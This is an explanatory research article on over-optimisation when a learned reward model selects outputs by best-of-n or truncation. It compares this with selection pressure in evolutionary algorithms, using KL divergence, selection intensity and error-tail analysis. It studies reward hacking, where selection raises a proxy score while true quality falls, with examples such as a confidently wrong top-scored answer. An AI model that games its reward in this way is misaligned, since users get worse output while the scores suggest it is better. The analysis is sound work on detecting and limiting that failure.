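# Selection pressure and over-optimisation when a learned reward model picks the best outputs

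## How a reward model selects outputs and how an evolutionary algorithm selects parents

A language model writes text by drawing one fragment after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different outputs on different tries, some better than others. An easy way to improve on a single try is to draw several outputs and keep the best. Asking people to judge each one would take too long, so developers use a second program, called a reward model, which they train on human judgements to score every output. Drawing more outputs and keeping only the top scorer raises the score. The quality that the score is meant to measure often rises too at first, but beyond some point it may fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

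Engineers were selecting candidates by score long before language models existed. An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design, such as a timetable or a lens, by keeping a population of candidates, scoring them, and making new ones mostly from high-scoring parents. People who build these algorithms have long known that selecting too hard can ruin a search. Their experience might help developers of language models decide how hard to select, but it is difficult to transfer because the classic problem in evolutionary algorithms is that the search gets stuck, whereas in over-optimisation the search does well at the wrong thing.

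### Where the score comes from

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial training, describes the standard recipe for a reward model. Labellers read a prompt with two outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model and attach a small final layer that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and an output together. Training adjusts this network until differences between the numbers predict the labellers' choices, according to a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

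P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The training loss for each labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred output one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

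Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 1.6 means nothing by itself. Labellers compare outputs for the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare. This is harmless as long as selection is between outputs for the same prompt.

A reward model predicts which output a labeller would prefer, which is slightly different from what a developer wants, a good output. The reward model's score is usually called the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is called the true reward. The true reward can rarely be measured directly, so experimenters ask people for their judgement, or check answers where the prompt has a right answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) saves the cost of human labels with a third method. It defines the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the true reward,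 uses that model to label comparisons, and trains smaller reward models on those labels.

Some of the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward exists before training starts. Labellers work in a controlled setting, and Lambert points out that developers can only hope the labellers' choices match what users will want later. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) add in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that good human labels are scarce and that aims such as safety are hard to reduce to a number. The reward model then adds more error by fitting the labels imperfectly.

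These errors are more likely on outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes the learned score as a reasonable approximation on typical outputs, which resemble that data. An atypical output can get a high score for a surface feature, such as its formatting, that happened to go with preferred answers in training. A reward model can therefore look accurate on a random sample of outputs and still be wrong about the few with the highest scores, which are the ones selected.

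### Best-of-n on one prompt

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n. The developer draws n outputs independently for one prompt, computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 01:15. How long is the journey?" and n is 5. The right answer is 2 hours 35 minutes. The scores below are invented, and the true reward is the mark out of ten that a careful reader would give.

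| Output | What it contains | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2 hours 35 minutes", without working | 0.4 | 7 |
| 2 | "3 hours 35 minutes", with a line of working | −0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | "2 hours 35 minutes", with a line of correct working | 1.1 | 9 |
| 4 | A remark about night trains, without an answer | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | "2 hours 25 minutes", in numbered steps under a heading, with a confident "check" at the end | 1.6 | 1 |

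Best-of-5 returns output 5, which is wrong. The reward model is still reasonably good. It ranks the first four outputs correctly and gets seven of the nine pairs in which the careful reader has a preference right. Both mistakes involve output 5, which it scores highest. Its lead over output 3 is only half a point, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a 62% chance that a labeller would prefer output 5. Best-of-n picks the output with the highest score, however small the lead.

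The order of the draws matters here as well. A developer who stopped after three or four draws would have returned output 3, the best answer. The fifth draw raised the winning proxy reward from 1.1 to 1.6 but cut the selected output's true reward from 9 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, each extra output drawn is another chance for a score to be far higher than the output deserves.

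Over-optimisation occurs when more selection raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. These averages are taken over many prompts and many draws, so a single bad winner is only bad luck. Over-optimisation begins where the average true reward peaks, a point Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. Many papers say "reward hacking" where Gao and colleagues say "overoptimization". Both teams connect over-optimisation with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

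Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. With over-optimisation, the gain in proxy reward can carry over to new prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

### Keeping a top fraction

With many prompts, a second method is truncation selection, which ranks all the candidates together and keeps only a top fraction, such as the best 10%. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs each. The best outputs for each prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the best five of all twenty outputs instead replaces the fifth prompt's 0.6 with a second output from the third prompt, which scores 0.7, so none of the fifth prompt's outputs are kept.

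Both methods keep a quarter of the candidates, but truncation across prompts also chooses among the prompts. This is a problem because the reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts. If it gives higher scores to all replies to recipe requests, the top 10% will fill up with recipes, regardless of quality. This problem doesn't arise with a single prompt, where keeping the top one of n outputs is the same as best-of-n.

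Selection favours high-scoring candidates more strongly when the reward model picks from more outputs (a larger n) or the evolutionary algorithm keeps a smaller fraction of candidates as parents. Two measures allow comparisons of this selection pressure across settings. Selection intensity is the rise in the mean score after one round of selection, divided by the spread of the scores. KL divergence measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones.

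### The loop of an evolutionary algorithm

*Evolutionary Computing*, a short introduction to the field by Eiben and Schoenauer, traces the idea of applying Darwin's principles to automated problem solving to the 1950s. During the 1960s, groups in the United States and Germany separately developed three versions, which all use the same loop. In a design problem with ten yes-or-no choices, for example, a string of ten ones and zeros describes each candidate.

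1. The program creates a population of, say, fifty random strings.
2. It computes the fitness of each string. The fitness function is whatever formula, simulation or test the engineer has chosen to stand for the quality of a design.
3. It selects parents, with a bias towards high fitness.
4. It recombines them: a child might take its first four digits from one parent and the other six from a second.
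5. It mutates the children by flipping each digit with a small probability, such as one in ten.
6. It scores the children and lets them replace some or all of the old population. This is the next generation, and the loop returns to step 3.

The third step has many variants. Whitacre (2007), in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, lists truncation selection among the common ones. The program ranks the population and draws parents only from the best fraction, just as truncation selection does for outputs. In tournament selection, the program draws q individuals at random and makes the best of them a parent. This is the same as best-of-n with n = q, except that a tournament draws from a population shaped by earlier tournaments, whereas best-of-n draws from a model that sampling does not change.

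Eiben and Schoenauer describe the loop as a balance between selection, which pushes the population towards higher quality but reduces its variety, and recombination and mutation, which restore variety. When selection is too strong relative to the other two, the population converges prematurely. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, defines premature convergence as the collapse of the population into copies of one candidate, or a set of very similar ones, before the search has explored the possibilities properly.

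Sudholt's standard example is a function with two hills. The fitness of a string is the number of its ones or the number of its zeros, whichever is larger, so fitness rises towards all ones and towards all zeros. One version adds a bonus for all ones, which makes that string the single best solution. With ten-digit strings and a bonus of one point, all zeros scores 10 and all ones scores 11.

If one string reaches all zeros first, its copies score higher than the strings still halfway up the other hill and replace them. Once every member of the population is all zeros, recombination can only produce the same string again. A mutation that flips two or three digits produces a worse string, which does not survive if the program always discards the least fit. The only way out is to flip all ten digits at once. With a one-in-ten chance of flipping each digit, this happens about once in ten billion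 children, so the search has effectively stopped.

### Getting stuck, and succeeding at the wrong thing

The fitness function in that example ranks strings correctly, and would give all ones the higher score if the search produced that string. Premature convergence is a failure to find the candidate that the fitness function ranks highest. The engineer can recognise it from the fitness scores, since the best score stops rising although a higher one is possible.

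Evolutionary algorithms also have the opposite problem, in which selection raises fitness scores without producing the intended behaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of it. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks and wanted them to learn to move over land. He measured their fitness by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid, and reached high speeds by falling over when the simulation began. Some added a somersault and went further.

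The search found high fitness in this case without getting stuck, so more mutation or a more varied population could only have helped it find better ways of falling. Sims improved the test by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement. Over-optimisation in the strict sense also requires the true reward to fall as selection goes on, and this case may not qualify, because early creatures that barely moved may have had little walking ability to lose. But both this case and the train journey went wrong because the function driving selection was wrong about the top candidates.

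A developer who watches only the score will notice premature convergence, because the score stops improving. Over-optimisation is harder to detect because the score keeps rising, so finding it requires another measure, such as human readers or an answer key. The two problems also need different remedies, and the remedy for one can worsen the other. A search that stalls early may stop before it reaches the candidates on which the score is most wrong. Restoring variety would get the search moving again, but could also lead it to those candidates.

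### What becomes of the winners

Whether a language model is open to both premature convergence and over-optimisation depends on what the developer does with the selected outputs. Best-of-n at answering time returns the highest-scoring output to the user and leaves the model unchanged, so later outputs are drawn from the same distribution and are just as varied. Premature convergence cannot occur because there is no population to collapse, but a large n is enough to cause over-optimisation.

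The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, which means continuing its training on them so that it produces more text like them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. Gao and colleagues use the same name for plain best-of-n. One cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning is a round. After a round, the next candidates come from the changed model, much as children in an evolutionary algorithm come from selected parents. If the reward model overrated any of the selected outputs, the model has also learned to reproduce their faults.

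## Measuring selection pressure on one scale

The setting that controls selection pressure is n in best-of-n, the fraction kept or the tournament size in an evolutionary algorithm, and a temperature in some other methods. These settings have no common unit, so it isn't obvious whether best-of-16 selects harder than keeping the top 10%. KL divergence and selection intensity both supply a unit, but keeping the top 10% is clearly the harder selection only in KL divergence, since the two settings have nearly equal selection intensity.

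### How far selection moves the outputs

The calculation is easier if each output's raw score is replaced with its quantile u, the share of the model's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model normally writes for that prompt. Before selection, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the raw scores are distributed. Khalaf and colleagues make the same substitution. It doesn't affect which outputs best-of-n or truncation selection picks, because both depend only on the order of the scores.

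To calculate the KL divergence, take the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection made each selected output more likely, then average over the selected outputs. The result is in nats. Keeping the top half makes every survivor twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping the top fraction t makes every survivor 1/t times as likely, so

KL = log(1/t)

This comes to 2.30 nats for the top 10% and 4.61 for the top 1%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for a developer who draws outputs one at a time and stops at the first one that reaches a threshold. If a fraction t of outputs reach the threshold, the developer needs 1/t draws on average.

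With best-of-n, the factor depends on the output's quantile. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n draws have quantiles below u, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n is the winner's density, n u^(n−1). The density before selection was 1 everywhere, so n u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability. For n = 16, selection makes an output at the very top 16 times as likely and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely.

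The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n−1) log u, and the remaining step is to average it over winners. The average of log u is −1 for a single draw and −1/n for the winner of n draws, which gives

KL = log n + (n−1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues used n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

The same density gives the winner's average quantile, n/(n + 1). This is also the chance that the winner outscores one fresh output from the model. Each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh one does so with probability 1/(n + 1).

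### Where the best-of-n formula is too high

The derivation assumes that the quantile is continuous, so that no two draws are ever the same output. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and their simplest example shows how far it can exceed the true value.

Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2^n. Even perfect selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

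The error depends on how likely the n draws are to contain repeats. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-100 with a δ of one in ten million, this bound is about 0.002 nats. Any particular wording of a reply several paragraphs long usually has a probability far below one in ten million, so the formula is accurate for long replies.

Beirami and colleagues, however, tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", and found the formula loose even at n of about 20. They propose a better estimate that uses the probability the original model gave to the selected output. Published graphs based on the old formula can overstate, but never understate, how far best-of-n moved a model.

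### How far selection raises the score

Selection intensity measures the gain in score:

I = (mean score after selection − mean score before) / standard deviation before

*Let's Get Ready to Rumble* (Sastry and Goldberg, 2004) traces selection intensity from population genetics to evolutionary algorithms, where theorists took it up in the early 1990s. Animal breeders also use it, as in a dairy programme that Dekkers describes in *Basic Principles of Response to Selection*. The programme picks the best 2% of bulls to father the next generation of bulls, an intensity of 2.42. It keeps 90% of cows to breed replacements for the herd, an intensity of 0.19.

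To calculate an intensity in advance, we have to assume a distribution of scores, usually a normal one. For truncation selection, the mean of the part above the cut-off is then the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept. The cut-off for the top 10% is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.1755, so the intensity is 1.75.

For best-of-n, the intensity is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With two draws it is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Larger n generally requires numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results up to n = 200.

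Best-of-10 and selecting the top 10% both keep one output in ten, but best-of-10 has an intensity of 1.54, compared with 1.75 for the top 10%. About 35% of groups of ten contain no output from the model's top 10%, and best-of-10 still keeps one from each of them. Other groups contain several such outputs, and best-of-10 discards all but one. Keeping the best 2 of 20 gives 1.64, and the intensity approaches 1.75 as the pool grows with the fraction kept fixed at one in ten. Breeders with small herds correct their intensities downwards for the same reason.

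In an evolutionary algorithm with a large population, a tournament of size s has the same selection intensity as best-of-s, which is 0.56 for s = 2 and 1.77 for s = 16. The s individuals are independent draws from the current fitness distribution, so the winner's quantile u has density s u^(s−1), exactly as in best-of-s. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* predicts selection pressure from tournament size in this way, and Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* lists the same result.

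This equality covers one round of choosing parents. The next generation has a new mean and spread, and the 0.56 then refers to the new spread. Many evolutionary algorithms also select which individuals to delete, so tournament size alone understates their selection pressure. Cantú-Paz calculates that an algorithm can choose its parents at random and still exert considerable pressure by always deleting the worst individuals.

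The normal assumption matters most at large n. If scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, best-of-1,000 has an intensity of 1.73, because no score can exceed the top of the range. The intensity is 3.24 with normal scores and 6.49 with an exponential distribution, which has many more very high scores. The KL divergence is 5.91 nats in all three cases.

### Putting a temperature on the same scales

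Best-of-n and truncation keep some outputs and discard the rest. Exponential reweighting is gentler. It multiplies the probability of every output by e^(λr), where r is the output's score and λ is the inverse temperature, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. At λ = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and a large λ (a low temperature) concentrates probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

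Khalaf and colleagues start from a standard problem in training language models, which is to maximise the average proxy reward minus the KL divergence divided by λ. Exponential reweighting is the exact solution, so no other distribution reaches the same average score with a smaller KL divergence.

If the scores are normal with standard deviation σ, exponential reweighting slides the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width. The results are very simple:

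I = λσ and KL = (λσ)²/2

We therefore learn little about selection pressure from the temperature until we know the spread of the scores. With λ = 1, the intensity is 0.5 if the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2 if their standard deviation is 2.

Developers can't sample from the reweighted distribution directly, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over every possible output. They can approximate it with soft best-of-n, in which they draw n outputs as usual, then pick one at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λr). In the train example, each of the five answers has a 20% chance of being picked at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the top scorer has a 47% chance and the runner-up 29%. At λ = 5, these chances become 92% and 8%, so the method is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-5.

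Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a limit on how far soft best-of-n can move a model. When the scores are quantiles between 0 and 1,

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)e^(−λ)) )

The right-hand side never exceeds λ, however large n becomes. Each extra draw adds pressure in ordinary best-of-n, but in soft best-of-n the temperature limits that pressure. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches exponential reweighting.

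Khalaf and colleagues introduce another approximation, Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting instead of two. For each prompt, the developer draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. Averaging the density n u^(n−1) over these values of n gives (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)). Unlike n, μ can take any positive value, so the developer can vary the pressure smoothly. When Best-of-Poisson and exponential reweighting of the quantiles reach the same average quantile, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats.

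### The settings side by side

The table assumes normal scores and, for the truncation rows, a large pool of outputs for one prompt. Its last column gives the minimum KL divergence possible at the same intensity, which exponential reweighting achieves.

| Setting | Average quantile | Selection intensity | KL divergence (nats) | Minimum KL at that intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
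| Best-of-16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 | 1.75 | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| Top 1% | 0.995 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 3.55 |

Best-of-16 sampling and truncation to the top 10% both raise the mean score by about 1.76 standard deviations. Exponential reweighting achieves the same rise with about 1.55 nats, while best-of-16 uses 1.84 and truncation uses 2.30. The extra nats come from narrowing the distribution. Reweighting leaves the standard deviation of the scores at 1, while best-of-16 reduces it to 0.54 and truncation to 0.41.

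Truncation uses draws more efficiently than best-of-n. Keeping the top 10% takes ten draws for each output kept, while best-of-16 takes sixteen. Beirami and colleagues find the same trade-off between best-of-n and drawing until an output reaches a threshold. Drawing to a threshold raises the score more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n raises it more for a given KL divergence.

They also describe best-of-n as almost optimal, because they measure the gain by the win rate against the original model, which equals the average quantile. Best-of-16 has an average quantile of 0.94, and the distribution that reaches that average with the fewest nats uses only 0.002 nats less. The gap between 1.84 and 1.55 nats is larger because it comes from measuring the gain in standard deviations. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th is a large gain in standard deviations but a tiny one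 in quantiles, and exponential reweighting of the raw scores reaches the highest scores more often than best-of-16 does.

The values in the intensity column grow slowly. Going from 4 draws to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. This is because the upper tail of the normal curve shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2) at z standard deviations above the mean. The best of n draws tends to lie near the point that only one output in n exceeds, and setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 log n).

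This is an upper limit, and it is loose for small n. For n = 16 it gives 2.35, while the true figure is 1.77. But it does describe how intensity grows with n. Doubling the intensity of best-of-4 takes about 31 draws, and doubling it again takes about 30,000. Ten billion draws would produce an average maximum of only 6.45.

KL divergence grows roughly as log n, so intensity grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. For exponential reweighting of normal scores, I is exactly √(2 KL). Aminian and colleagues show that, whether or not the scores are normal, the average on the quantile scale can rise above its starting value of 0.5 by at most √(KL/2). Gao and colleagues plot their reward curves against the square root of KL divergence, reasoning that KL behaves like a squared distance.

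### Equal KL divergence, unequal optimisation

With a budget of 2.30 nats, truncation reaches an intensity of 1.75, best-of-26 reaches 1.98 and exponential reweighting reaches 2.15. These methods differ only in how they favour high scores. The difference in intensity at the same budget can be far larger for a method that also changes the outputs in ways unrelated to the score.

Suppose one reply in a hundred from the original model opens with a certain stock phrase, and after training every reply does. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.61 nats. Keeping only the top 1% of replies by score would give the same divergence, yet the stock phrase may not change the score at all. Conversely, if a model that refuses half of all requests stops refusing altogether, users would certainly notice, but the divergence can be as low as 0.69 nats.

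Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model in many small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to over-optimise them. In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the original model, and KL divergence grows only with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step changed, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works well for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method, but should not be used to compare them between methods. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward.

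Selection intensity is closer to that second comparison, because it measures the rise in the score itself. It is also limited, because it covers only the mean. Cantú-Paz warns that algorithms with equal intensity may leave different amounts of variety, and repeats a rule of thumb that engineers should prefer the one that leaves the widest spread of fitness. Blickle and Thiele (1995) calculate that spread, and the loss of diversity, for the common selection schemes.

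Two selection methods of equal intensity can favour different candidates when scores are noisy. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, by Goschin, Littman and Ackley, compares truncation with proportional selection, in which an individual's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. In a very large population, proportional selection optimises average fitness, whereas truncation optimises order statistics, which depend on how a candidate ranks. Suppose one candidate always scores 1, and another scores 0 or 1.8 with equal chance, an average of 0.9. Proportional selection favours the first candidate, but truncation with a cut-off at 1.5 can keep only the second. Best-of-n has a similar bias at large n, so a style of answering with widely varying scores can supply most of the winners despite a slightly lower average.

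Both scales also leave out the true reward. Breeders have the same difficulty, because they select on an estimate of an animal's genetic merit. Dekkers predicts the real gain by multiplying the intensity by the correlation between estimated and true merit, and by the standard deviation of true merit. This assumes a linear relation between estimated and true merit. As long as the relation is linear and the correlation is positive, stronger selection always brings more real gain, so over-optimisation can begin only where the relation stops being linear.

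## Why true quality can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger

Random errors alone don't have to cause over-optimisation. If a reward model's errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad outputs, stronger selection partly favours outputs that scored too high by chance, but the true reward keeps rising. It can fall only if, near the top of the ranking, outputs with higher scores start to be worse on average. This can happen when the errors have heavy tails or are larger for bad outputs than for good ones.

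### Normal errors and the breeder's equation

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error, both are normally distributed, and the error has nothing to do with the true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of an output with a given score is then

expected true reward = mean true reward + h × (proxy reward − mean proxy reward)

h = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

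The formula holds for every output, so it also holds for the average of the selected outputs. The gain in true reward is a fraction h of the gain in proxy reward, however strong the selection is.

If the true reward and the error each have a variance of 1, h is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-16 has a selection intensity of 1.77, so it raises the proxy reward by 2.50 and the true reward by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy reward by 4.58 and the true reward by 2.29. The gap between the two grows from 1.25 to 2.29, so a developer who trusts the scores will overestimate the improvement by more, but the outputs are still getting better.

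Animal breeders use the same relation, which they call the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, and the response is how far their offspring exceed it. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If the chosen cows give 1,000 kg more milk than average and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give about 300 kg more. The other 700 kg came from feed, health and other advantages that the daughters don't inherit. In best-of-n, the shortfall comes from reward model errors that raise an output's score without improving its quality.

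A perfect reward model would have raised the true reward by 1.77 with 16 draws and by 3.24 with 1,000. Yu and colleagues treat this gain as the upper limit for any method of choosing among n outputs. Noise of this size therefore removes about 29% of the possible gain at every n.

Researchers call this loss regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest of the four to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. With normal distributions, the correction multiplies each score's distance from the average by h. This gives an unbiased forecast of quality but doesn't change the ranking, so the same output wins.

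Gao and colleagues point out that this mechanism alone could never make true reward fall. True reward did fall in their experiments, so either the errors weren't of this simple kind or something else also contributed.

### What best-of-n depends on

We can describe any reward model, whatever its errors, with a single curve. Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of outputs at score quantile u, so that Q(0.5) is the mean quality of outputs with a median score. The winner of n draws has a quantile with density n u^(n−1), so the average true reward of best-of-n is

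V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis of over-optimisation on this identity.

The effect of one more draw is also simple:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner. The weight u^n (1 − u) is the chance that the first n draws all fall below quantile u and the new one lands above it. Multiplying this weight by dQ(u), the change in quality at u, and summing over all u gives the expected benefit of the extra draw. The weight is never negative, so an extra draw can lower expected quality only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls as u approaches 1, V(n) also has a single peak.

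The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the result of n draws depends mainly on the top 1/n of outputs. The winner comes from the model's top 1% almost half the time with 64 draws, and about 4% of the time with four.

Suppose an output's mean true reward equals its quantile by reward-model score, except that the top 1% of outputs are nonsense with a true reward of 0. The selected output's average true reward is 0.49 with one draw and peaks at about 0.81 with 9 or 10. It drops below the single-draw average by 70 draws and reaches 0.36 with 100. Going from nine draws to ten raises the winner's average quantile by less than 0.01, so even a small extra risk of picking nonsense cancels the gain. The rule that a fault in the top 1/n of outputs starts to do harm at about n draws is therefore only approximate, and a severe fault can outweigh the remaining gains much sooner.

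Reward model errors confined to a very small fraction of outputs have little effect when n is small. Gui and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top fraction δ of outputs can alter V(n) by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. If the reward model is wrong only about the top one in 10,000 outputs, V(16) changes by at most 0.16% of the range. But best-of-10,000 would pick one of those outputs 63% of the time. So even if V(n) rises up to the largest n a developer has tested, it may still fall at larger n.

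### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues classify the behaviour of true reward by the slope of Q at its two ends.

| Their name | Q at the lowest scores | Q at the highest scores | True reward as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
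| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Falls from the start |

In practice n starts at 1, so the very lowest scores matter less than the table suggests. Going from one draw to two weights each change in Q by u(1 − u), which is largest at the median. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that when every answer is either right or wrong, a second draw helps exactly when a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one more than half the time. Developers often judge reward models by this kind of pairwise accuracy, which shows how quality first changes as n increases, but quality at large n depends on the highest scores, which appear in only a tiny share of random pairs.

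Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turns than Q has. Khalaf and colleagues claim too much when they state as a theorem that true reward turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose outputs are ranked by the learned reward, and the true reward is 0 below the median, 1 from the median to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th percentile, and 1 above that. The average true reward is 0.40 for a single output, 0.60 for best-of-3, less than 0.01 for best-of-60, and about 0.63 for best-of-10,000, so it turns twice.

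Q can also have several turns in more ordinary cases than this example. If Q peaks at one quantile for easy prompts and at another for hard prompts, the average over all prompts can have two peaks even though each group has only one. A developer who stops at the first decline may miss a later improvement.

### How the tail of the error decides

An output can get a very high score because it is good or because the reward model made an unusually large error. Whether Q eventually falls depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's score for each answer is the true reward plus an independent error. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three error distributions.

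| Error distribution | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 55% |

A good answer with a score of 10 needs an error of 9, while a bad answer needs an error of 10. Under a normal distribution, an error of 9 is more than 10,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution used here, each extra unit makes an error less likely by the same factor, e (about 2.72), so the chance that the answer is good stays at 73% as the score rises. Student's t has a heavy tail, so very large errors are rare but not much rarer than slightly smaller ones. Because an error of 20 is nearly as likely as one of 19, a score of 20 gives almost no information about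 whether the answer is good, and the chance drifts back to 50%, the share of good answers before selection.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for a bounded true reward and independent errors:

- With normal errors, best-of-n keeps improving and approaches the highest possible true reward, though very slowly.
- With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the starting mean and the maximum.
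- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the starting mean. If any number of draws beats a single one, there must be a peak in between.

In the heavy-tailed case, where the peak falls depends mostly on how heavy the tail is. Student's t distribution has a lighter tail when it has more degrees of freedom. For answers that are good half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate a peak at 5 draws with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly moved these peaks and mainly changed their height.

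They also ran simulations with up to 512 draws, at correlations between true and proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.95. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, true reward eventually began to fall at every correlation, even 0.95, though a higher correlation changed where the decline began and made it smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall. The advantage over a single draw shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν), where n is the number of draws and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At 512 draws, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30.

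Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to make true quality eventually decline. If a reward model makes normally distributed errors on 99.9% of outputs and heavy-tailed errors on the rest, nearly all of the extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors once selection is strong enough. A smaller share delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had earlier proved a similar division for a true reward with no upper limit. They considered selecting every output above a score threshold, as truncation selection does, and raising the threshold indefinitely. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the selected outputs end up no better on average than unselected ones, but if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, their average true reward grows without limit.

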